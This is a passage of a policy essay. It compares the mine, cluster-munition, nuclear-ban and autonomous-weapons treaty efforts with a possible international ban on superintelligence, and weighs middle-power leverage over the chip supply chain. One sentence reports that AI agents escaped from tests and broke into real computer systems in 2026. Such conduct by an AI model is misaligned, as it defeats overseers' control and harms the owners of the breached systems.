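The treaty's members have done most of what they promised. Human Rights Watch found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008, although someone used them in Mali, a member, in May 2026. Forty-two members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Eighteen states, all outside the treaty, still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. UN News (2025) reported that another eighteen have stopped production and that all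 of those except Argentina have joined the treaty.

Clearance teams made 163 square kilometres of mined land safe in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) attributes 95% of the cleared land to members of the mine ban, and 81% to Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq. Croatia is now free of known minefields. The United States is not a member, but it was the largest funder of this work worldwide until it froze foreign aid in February 2025, and its funding probably did more for the treaty's purpose than most countries' signatures did.

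### Five countries leave the mine ban

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty. Its parliament approved the withdrawal by 103 votes to 1 in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions. Its government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not rule out a weapon it might need for its defence.

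Twelve days later, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban as well, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, made a similar recommendation in April. All five parliaments agreed by large majorities.

| Country | Parliamentary vote in 2025 | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14 on 16 April | 27 December 2025 |
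| Lithuania | 107–0 on 8 May | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1 on 4 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18 on 19 June | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413–15 on 25 June | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw until the fighting ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw on 29 June 2025, and in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. At their meeting in Geneva that December, the other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine to keep working with them but imposed no penalty. The rule against leaving during a war, one of the treaty's strictest terms, failed the first time a member fighting for its survival challenged it.

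Finland has gone furthest since leaving. In October 2026 it announced a plan to restart domestic production and build a million antipersonnel mines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). The mines will cost about €100 million and should reach the army by 2028 (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин*). Poland also plans to make mines for its eastern border and may export some to Ukraine. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned that the Finnish plan would endanger civilians and reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

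### Do these bans hold only where countries feel safe?

The withdrawals fit that explanation well. All five countries lie on or near Russia's border and left after Russia had invaded a neighbour. Finland and Poland became full members only in 2012, when relations with Russia were calmer. South Korea, which faces a threat from the North, never joined. Most of the 162 remaining members have found the promise easy to keep because nobody is threatening to invade them, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they would do in Finland's position.

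In defense of the treaty, some delegations in Geneva rejected the claim that mines are useful enough to justify the harm they cause. A country that overestimates a weapon's usefulness may leave a treaty without gaining any security. Defenders also point out that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined. Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, told The National that the cluster munition treaty "keeps delivering results to affected communities", but warned that countries outside it were putting those gains at risk.

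Members of the mine ban treaty disagreed about how strongly to defend it. Their final report from Geneva expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. A harsher response might have discouraged other countries from leaving, but Finland and Poland were unlikely to worry more about the disapproval of distant states than about a possible Russian attack.

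Norway is the defenders' best example. It borders Russia and belongs to NATO, like the countries that left, but its government decided in 2025 to stay in the mine ban. Lebanon joined soon after a war with Israel, while Israeli strikes continued. So not every country that feels threatened rejects the ban. But Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities. Lebanon has many mine victims, and its army could not keep Israel out with minefields. Countries seem most likely to leave when they feel threatened and believe the banned weapon would help.

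That condition matters for AI because governments often describe advanced AI as a source of military strength. A country that believed superintelligence would protect it from a rival would have a stronger reason to leave a ban than Finland had to leave the mine treaty, because mines can only slow an invading army.

The treaty did leave Finland with one lasting constraint. After joining, Finland destroyed about a million antipersonnel mines, finishing in 2015. It now needs about two years and €100 million to replace them. If it had kept its mines and only promised not to use them, it could have laid them as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

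## What has the nuclear ban treaty changed?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from almost any involvement with nuclear weapons. Its supporters used the method of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns against weapons that the major powers consider essential to their security. They have also collected pledges from thousands of legislators and more than a thousand cities, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

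### From three conferences to a treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries may have nuclear weapons for the time being, and all members must pursue disarmament. By 2010 many of the other members had lost patience with the five. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. A large majority of states took part, according to *Treaty overview* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Hundreds of campaigners also came, mostly coordinated by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in 2007 and modeled on the campaign to ban landmines.

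In December 2016 the UN General Assembly decided to hold negotiations under its own rules, which allow decisions by vote, so no nuclear-armed state could block the text. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining.

The one vote against the treaty came from the Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part. The Dutch government attended because its parliament wanted it to, after a petition with more than 45,000 signatures, but parliament could not get it to vote in favor.

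The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. Article 1 forbids members from ever developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not help anyone else do these things, or let another state keep nuclear weapons on their territory. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye all host American bombs. If one of them joined, it would have 90 days to get the bombs removed, a deadline that members set in 2022. A nuclear-armed state would have up to ten years to destroy its arsenal. The treaty text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), leaves members to choose an authority to verify the destruction.

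*Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reported that by December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Together they make up just over half of the world's states. The parties alone exceed the third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point, but few other states are joining. ICAN's *Annual Report 2025* counted 99 parties and signatories at the end of that year, so the total grew by only two in eleven months. At least 21 governments that voted for the text in 2017 have never signed it.

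Most parties already belonged to regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia or Central Asia. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* describes the ban as reinforcing commitments states had already made. For these members, the ban is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

### The first Review Conference

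The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with a video message urging the remaining countries to ratify, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The delegates adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

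The declaration condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and calls on every state outside the treaty to join. It also promises dialogue with those states, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. Consensus was fairly easy to reach because the governments that believe in deterrence weren't members.

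The NPT's review conference, which includes the five original nuclear powers, had ended in May without an agreed declaration after four weeks of talks (Lennon (2026), *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Diplomats could therefore pursue disarmament through the ban treaty, whose members agreed on it but had no nuclear weapons, or through the NPT, which included some nuclear powers but whose conference had failed to reach agreement.

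Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, did not attend the ban treaty's conference even as an observer. Opposition lawmakers and survivors of the bombings went to New York without their government. Asagiri reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government was considering an emergency exception to Japan's long-standing policy against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

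### Two thousand legislators and a thousand cities

ICAN, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, now has 731 partner organisations in 113 countries. It asks sitting members of national, state and regional parliaments to sign a Parliamentary Pledge. According to ICAN, signers promise to work for their own countries to sign and ratify the nuclear ban treaty, and can join by sending an email from their official account. By the end of 2025, 2,189 legislators from 27 countries had signed, 57 of them that year.

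The text is more demanding than ControlAI's statement for British politicians, but it sets no minimum amount of work, so a member who asks one parliamentary question has arguably kept the promise.

Many signers come from countries that would have to change their policies to join the treaty. Undated figures from NuclearBan.US, an American partner of ICAN, show nearly 250 signers in Italy, over 200 in Australia, 140 in the United Kingdom and 130 in Germany. The group counts more than 1,000 in all countries outside the treaty, including only nine members of the US Congress.

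The British figure is slightly higher than ControlAI's 125. Yet Britain increased its nuclear arsenal in 2025, according to ICAN's annual report, and preparations began for it to host American nuclear weapons again. A list of that size has not restrained a British government on nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious reason to expect a better result on AI.

ICAN launched its Cities Appeal in November 2018. A city that signs declares that it is "deeply concerned about the grave threat that nuclear weapons pose to communities" (ICAN, 2025) and calls on its national government to join the treaty. Eighty-six cities and towns signed in 2025, including Marseille, Perth and Athens, bringing the total to 1,070. Athens was the twelfth capital of a NATO country to sign. PAX's *ICAN Cities Appeal* also lists Washington, Berlin, Rome and Oslo, as well as Manchester, where Britain's nuclear-free zones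 began in 1980. According to ICAN, Paris was the second capital of a nuclear-armed state to join, and some cities have also promised to divest from weapons producers.

Twelve NATO capitals have asked their governments to join the treaty, which no NATO government has done. ICAN says a 2025 tour of Italy had a "swift and tangible" political impact, because the opposition Democratic Party then introduced a resolution in parliament. But the resolution asked only for constructive engagement with the treaty, and Italy still hosts American nuclear bombs.

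### When supporters take office

A few people who pledged to support the treaty later led governments. Katrín Jakobsdóttir had signed ICAN's pledge before she became prime minister of Iceland in 2017. Iceland has no army and hosts no nuclear weapons, so joining would have required no change to its own forces. But it belongs to NATO, and she governed with two parties to the right of her own. Iceland had not signed the treaty when she left office in 2024.

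In December 2018, while Australia's Labor Party was in opposition, Anthony Albanese proposed the motion that committed the party to sign and ratify the treaty once in government. It said the government would first take account of verification, the treaty's relationship with the NPT and the prospects of universal support. These conditions gave him room to delay. He has been prime minister since May 2022, and Australia hasn't signed.

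In October 2022, Albanese's government abstained on the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, which Australia had previously voted against. The US embassy in Canberra responded by publicly warning that the treaty would not allow the American nuclear protection Australia relies on. The abstention is some evidence that a pledge can have an effect, since Albanese went further than his conservative predecessors, though it was about the smallest change he could have made.

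Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand supported the treaty and joined it, and none of them counted on nuclear weapons for protection. The Philippines also joined. It has a defence treaty with the United States but, unlike Japan, doesn't treat American nuclear weapons as part of its defence. A government's reliance on nuclear weapons for protection seems to predict whether it will join much better than its leader's earlier promises do.

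### How Sweden backed away

Sweden was not in NATO in 2017 and had campaigned for disarmament since giving up its own nuclear weapons programme decades earlier. It voted for the treaty, and its foreign minister, Margot Wallström, favoured signing it.

Within weeks, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, warning that signing would damage Sweden's military cooperation with the United States and NATO. Sweden had depended more on that cooperation since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It hoped for American help in a crisis, but no treaty obliged the United States to give it.

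That October the government asked Lars-Erik Lundin, a former ambassador, to study the consequences of joining. His report, published in January 2019, recommended that Sweden not sign the treaty as it stood. He thought some of its central terms were unclear, its verification provisions were weak, and it could harm both the NPT and Sweden's defence cooperation. In July 2019 Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign for now but would attend the treaty's meetings as an observer.

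Sweden attended the treaty's first meeting in June 2022, a month after applying to join NATO. It joined the alliance in March 2024. That May, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that Sweden might have to accept allied nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime. ICAN now lists Sweden among the countries that endorse nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia, which also voted for the treaty in 2017, is on the same list because of its defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan.

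Sweden decided not to sign two and a half years before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American pressure fits the timing better than the invasion does, and Lundin's report openly discussed the harm to defence cooperation. By the test for influence, the best-documented influence in the Swedish case is that of a nuclear power on a state considering the ban. But the American warning carried weight because Sweden feared Russia, so American pressure and fear of Russia can't be fully separated as explanations.

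The letter also shows that the United States took the treaty seriously. In October 2016 it had circulated a paper urging its NATO allies to vote against even starting negotiations, because a ban could obstruct joint planning and the basing of its weapons. In the letter, sent four years later, it asked countries that had already ratified the treaty to withdraw. But it mostly worried about losing its allies' help, which it has kept so far.

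### NATO's observers stop coming

States that don't want to join may still attend the treaty's meetings as observers. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, observed the first meeting in Vienna in June 2022. Belgium, Germany and Norway returned for the second in November 2023. No NATO member took part in the third in March 2025.

By attending the Vienna meeting, Germany's government kept a promise that its three parties had made in their 2021 coalition agreement. Its delegation told the meeting that Germany could not join because the treaty conflicted with NATO's nuclear deterrence. In the year of the meeting, the government also decided to buy F-35 aircraft to carry the American nuclear bombs based in Germany. The coalition had promised only to observe, so it could do that without changing its nuclear policy.

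By March 2025, attending a conference that condemned nuclear deterrence had become more awkward for these countries, both at home and within NATO. Donald Trump had returned to office, and European governments were asking whether they could still rely on American protection. Some were discussing a larger role for French and British nuclear weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine is the usual explanation for these countries' absence, but it had already begun when they attended in 2022 and 2023.

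The March 2025 meeting drew 55 parties and 31 observers, according to Arms Control Today, so roughly a quarter of the treaty's members were missing too. Small states with few diplomats often miss UN meetings, so their absence needn't mean they have lost interest. Still, it suggests that the treaty is not a high priority for some members.

### Does the treaty move public opinion?

In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (2020), the political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan to test how firmly they supported the treaty. About 75% wanted the prime minister to sign it and parliament to ratify it, 17.7% were opposed, and 7.3% were undecided. A wide majority of every demographic group was in favour.

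The survey included an experiment that exposed some respondents to the Japanese government's policy arguments against the treaty, or to social pressure by telling them what other people thought. Neither turned opinion against the treaty. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) concluded that Japan's government would "not be able to hide from the Treaty". Six years later, the government declined even to send an observer.

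Americans were easier to persuade. In a similar experiment, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, showed respondents either official criticism of the treaty or cues about other people's views. Both could shift attitudes toward the treaty, but direct exposure to the government's substantive arguments, that the treaty would harm security or existing institutions, reduced support the most. None of the messages had much effect on how respondents felt about nuclear weapons themselves.

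Daarstad, Park and Balogh have since re-examined the American experiment in *A comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons replied in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, restating their main result that criticism from officials and other groups can significantly reduce support for the treaty, despite majority support for eliminating nuclear weapons.

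Both experiments measure how well support for the treaty holds up under criticism, not whether the treaty has made anyone more hostile to nuclear weapons, which a stigma would require. To test that, researchers would have to tell a random half of their respondents about the treaty and then ask all of them for their views on nuclear weapons. Even a clear effect might fade within weeks, and a survey can't reproduce the effect of years of campaigning.

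For campaigners against superintelligence, the worrying American result should outweigh the reassuring Japanese one, because a president who opposed a ban could also argue that it would harm national security.

### Investors, warheads and money

ICAN counted at least 133 financial institutions that had expressed support for the treaty by the end of 2025. Together they manage $4.7 trillion in assets, which is not the amount they have withdrawn from nuclear weapons companies. The count includes institutions that signed a statement or told the press they supported the treaty, as well as those that changed their investment policy.

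Some investors did change their policies. In January 2018, six months after the UN vote, the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP, one of Europe's largest, announced that it would sell its shares in companies involved in nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The timing makes it plausible that the treaty influenced the decision. Norway's government fund had been excluding such companies since the mid-2000s, so the treaty can't explain that policy.

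In early 2024, PAX and ICAN reported that 287 financial institutions had substantial investments in nuclear weapons producers. A year later they reported 260, but the value of the shares and bonds these investors held had risen from about $477 billion to about $514 billion, partly because defence shares had gone up. A fund that sells in a rising market gives up some profit. Since 2022, several European funds have also loosened their restrictions on arms companies.

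NuclearBan.US expects some of the treaty's member countries to interpret its ban on assistance as a ban on business with nuclear weapons manufacturers. That would hurt companies more than divestment does, but it would be hard to carry out. Boeing works on American nuclear missiles and Airbus co-owns the company that builds France's, so a country that refused to deal with either would struggle to buy large airliners.

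Meanwhile governments have kept ordering weapons, a decision over which lenders and shareholders have little influence. According to ICAN's annual report, China, India, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom enlarged their arsenals in 2025, and all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising theirs. China had about 270 warheads when the UN adopted the treaty and about 600 in 2025. ICAN's estimates of worldwide spending on nuclear weapons rose from about $73 billion in 2019 to about $100 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

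### Is the treaty building a stigma or weakening the NPT?

Few supporters expected quick results. The Arms Control Association accepts that the treaty alone will not eliminate any nuclear weapons, but thinks it can make them less legitimate. Before the treaty entered into force in 2021, Sauer and Reveraert (2018) discussed stigma as a possible effect in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*. On this view, stigmatization takes decades, as it did with slavery, so it is too early to judge the treaty.

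World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* makes a bolder claim, although it acknowledges that Nina Tannenwald, a leading scholar of the taboo against using nuclear weapons, has asked whether that taboo is "vanishing". Supporters' best example is probably the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022. Indonesia, which had signed the treaty, chaired the summit. The leaders' declaration, which Russia, China and the United States accepted, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", a few months after the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats. But India and China had their own reasons to discourage Russia from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and the declaration did not require any country to give up warheads.

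The United States, Britain and France said in July 2017 that they would never join the treaty. Critics in these countries argue that it puts pressure on democracies, where campaigners can organise freely, but not on Russia, China or North Korea. ICAN's own figures support the point about democracies, since all 57 legislators who took the pledge in 2025 came from Australia, Canada or European democracies. Chinese leaders also speak in favour of abolition. At a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin in November 2026, Xi Jinping said that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", according to ICAN, as quoted by Asagiri. He had used similar words in 2017, and since then he has more than doubled China's arsenal.

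However, one-sided pressure is dangerous only if it works, and no democracy has given up nuclear weapons or sent American ones home because of the treaty. Critics who say the treaty is useless and also that it disarms the West need to drop one claim or explain when they expect the disarmament to begin.

Present evidence gives little support to the other charge, that the treaty weakens the NPT by offering governments an alternative. NPT reviews failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026, but the 2015 conference failed over a proposed nuclear-free zone in the Middle East, two years before the ban treaty existed. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 because of wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied, and Asagiri attributes the 2026 failure partly to differences between the United States and Iran. No country has left the NPT for the ban treaty, whose members must keep the international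 inspections they have already accepted.

Further evidence could still settle the larger dispute. If the stigma is real, companies that make nuclear weapons should pay more to borrow than similar arms companies, or begin to leave the business as Textron left cluster munitions. Internal government papers might also show that officials rejected a new weapon or a base because of the treaty. Critics would have a stronger case if a country cited the treaty when refusing NPT inspections, or if a Western government disarmed under public pressure while Russia kept its weapons.

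The clearest sign of the treaty's influence would be a host country sending American nuclear bombs home against American wishes and citing the treaty as a reason. Belgium has come closest. In January 2020 its Chamber of Representatives voted 74 to 66 against a resolution asking the government to remove the bombs and prepare to join the treaty. The resolution would have passed if five members had changed sides, although the government could still have ignored it.

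## Could small and middle-sized states ban superintelligence without the United States and China?

Small and middle-sized states wrote the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons without the major powers. They could write one against superintelligence the same way, but it would protect them only if it also stopped American and Chinese companies. The closest current case is autonomous weapons, on which they have been trying to get a treaty since 2013.

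### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A coalition called Stop Killer Robots began campaigning against such weapons in April 2013. A year later governments took up the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that works by consensus and had failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

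Legislators supported the campaign early on. In 2018 the Belgian parliament asked its government to back a ban, and the European Parliament passed a similar resolution by 566 votes to 47. Stop Killer Robots also has a pledge for individual members of parliament who support a treaty. Belgium's government later became one of those leading the push for a treaty. Its parliament may have influenced this, but Belgium had also been early to ban landmines and cluster munitions, so the government might have supported a treaty anyway.

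More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in February 2023, followed by the Caribbean Community that September and West African states in April 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments in July 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026.

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against it, and China abstained. The United States voted for it, but the resolution was easy to support because it mainly asked Guterres for a report. In November 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution in committee, about as many as in 2023. The United States, which had been the most important supporter, voted against it, as did Russia.

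The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to start negotiations before Guterres's deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that Israel also opposed a binding treaty.

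*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, the key phrases were all in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

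At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a draft that would have committed them to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both had been removed. The members will now "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result, but Jurist reports the same outcome. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward".

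The size of the majority for a treaty on autonomous weapons is uncertain. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts all 98 as supporters, while Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Either way, there would be enough states to start negotiations elsewhere, as governments did for landmines. Løvold thinks serious supporters now have no other choice. They could probably finish a treaty quickly, but Russia, Israel and the United States would be free to ignore it.

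Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are in a weaker position than those who sought limits on AI weapons in Geneva. The Geneva talks dealt with technology that armies already use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and dozens of governments supported limits.

### What governments have told the UN about superintelligence

No national government appears to have officially endorsed a ban on superintelligence by early December 2026. The demands for one at the UN have come from private citizens. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Governments have not agreed on any such list. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, but neither can prohibit anything. The next month an American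 official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any central international control of AI.

A year later attitudes had changed, because AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders organised by Finland and Norway signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

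A ban would need both thresholds and verification. But under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, and the company could keep training its model while the governments met. The proposal also calls only for exploring the institution.

Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 plus the European Commission. The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names, but two of them are Finnish and one is the Commission's president, which leaves 20 countries. They include the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are not on the list, though others can still join.

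The speeches in the General Assembly that week came no closer to proposing a ban. Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Macron wanted more power to audit AI models but said that France intended to take part in the race to build them. President Lula of Brazil attacked a handful of technology companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned that AI's benefits would be shared unequally, and offered to host a global AI hub.

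The strongest official demand came from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. According to Brakel, Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, until research had made it safe. That would stop some of what leading companies are doing, but Türk speaks for his office, not for any government.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway went a little further in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) records their promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Companies whose stated goal is superintelligence would be unlikely to sign a promise to give it up, so their signatures suggest that the declaration poses little threat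 to them.

### A coalition of middle powers

The most detailed plan for acting without the major powers comes from Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Eva Behrens and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they argue that access to the best AI will determine almost everything else in world politics. Once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's systems will, in their view, also improve fastest, so its lead can only grow. Countries that cannot compete would have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty after winning.

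Amadori and colleagues then designed a treaty to avoid that outcome. Members would accept inspections and limits on AI development at home, and the plan borrows the verification articles for these from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Members would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

If a non-member country continued dangerous research, members would impose penalties in an order agreed beforehand: tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally an end to all economic ties. They would take each step together, so that the target could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

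The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could sign without bearing the economic cost of an embargo too small to work. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more expensive. Eventually the United States or China might decide that joining, and leaving its rival isolated, was better than continuing to race.

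Meeting both thresholds together would be hard. The European Union and Britain produce about a fifth of world output, so a few rich governments could meet the output threshold. But they have only about 6% of the world's people. To meet the population threshold, they would need India, or at least five other very populous countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria. India did not join the September call and voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

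Neither threshold measures control over AI. Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Australia, Brazil and India would together roughly satisfy both, but none of them makes the most advanced AI chips, the memory those chips need or complete machines for printing chips. An embargo by these eight countries could therefore withhold little besides access to their markets.

The coalition would also have trouble gathering evidence. Its penalties would depend on what researchers were doing in American and Chinese laboratories, but it would have no inspectors there. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the AI inside it is improving its successor. Much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from the companies' own reports, and a company that faced an embargo because of its disclosures would have good reason to stop publishing them. Britain, Canada and Australia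 also get much of their intelligence from the United States.

The threat of force is the least believable part of the plan. A country may defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers accept that it may strike first if an attack is imminent, but few would count computer research as an attack. Britain or France would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The states seeking a ban would therefore have to rely almost entirely on economic pressure.

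### Machines, chips and materials

Middle powers have leverage in the supply chain for AI chips. Of the things MIRI wants a coalition to control, these countries have most of the chip factories, but American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud computing infrastructure.

ASML needs licences from the Dutch government to export its most advanced machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The government has never let one go to China. It was willing to at first, but the United States objected and the licence lapsed in 2019. Dutch export controls therefore work, but the government used them against China at the request of the United States, its main ally, and with American support.

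Refusing American customers would be much harder. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop the parts from leaving. Under its export rules, the United States also claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology. Neither the Netherlands nor the United States could make the machines without the other, at least for several years. A refusal would also take effect slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have. Withholding spare parts and engineers would hurt them sooner.

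Taiwan could act faster, since TSMC makes nearly all of the chips themselves. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and possibly American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. By acting, it would risk its existence over a danger that the United States doesn't accept. Taiwan also isn't a UN member, so it would struggle even to join a treaty. TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually weaken Taiwan's position.

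South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to get data quickly enough. The only other large supplier is Micron, an American company that could not soon replace their output. So a Korean embargo might slow the production of AI chips within months. But South Korea relies on the United States, which has about 28,500 troops there, to help defend it against a nuclear-armed North Korea.

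Japanese companies dominate the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print chips, and make much of the equipment that applies them. Japan tried to use this position in July 2019, when it tightened export controls on photoresist and two other materials during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. Korean chipmakers found other sources, including a plant in Belgium, and increased production at home. They lost little output, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Using this kind of leverage can weaken it, because threatened customers start looking for alternatives.

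| Place | What it could withhold | Public position in autumn 2026 | What it needs from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, parts and repairs | Signed the September call and the Paris declaration | ASML's light sources; protection through NATO |
| Taiwan | The most advanced AI chips | On neither list | Weapons and help against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | On neither list | Troops and nuclear protection |
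| Japan | Photoresists and chipmaking equipment | On neither list | Troops and nuclear protection |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, land and power for data centres | Signed the September call | AI chips and weapons |

Few of the governments with the most leverage are making promises, and none of the five has promised to ban superintelligence. The legislators who have gone furthest are in Britain and Canada, which have much less to withhold. British-based Arm designs processors that many AI data centres use, but a Japanese company, SoftBank, owns most of it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay, hedge and align themselves with different powers on different AI questions. They do this to keep their options open, which makes them poor candidates for a treaty with automatic sanctions.

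Even a complete embargo would leave American companies with the chips they already own, and better methods would let them do more with those chips. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years. An embargo could delay superintelligence if companies still needed far more computing power to build it, but not if they already had enough.

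A new embargo on both countries would also hurt the United States more than China, which already lacks legal access to many of the best chips and machines and has spent years developing its own. The embargo could therefore help China catch up. Amadori and colleagues want to slow both countries, but American officials would very probably see the coalition as helping China.

### Data centres and markets

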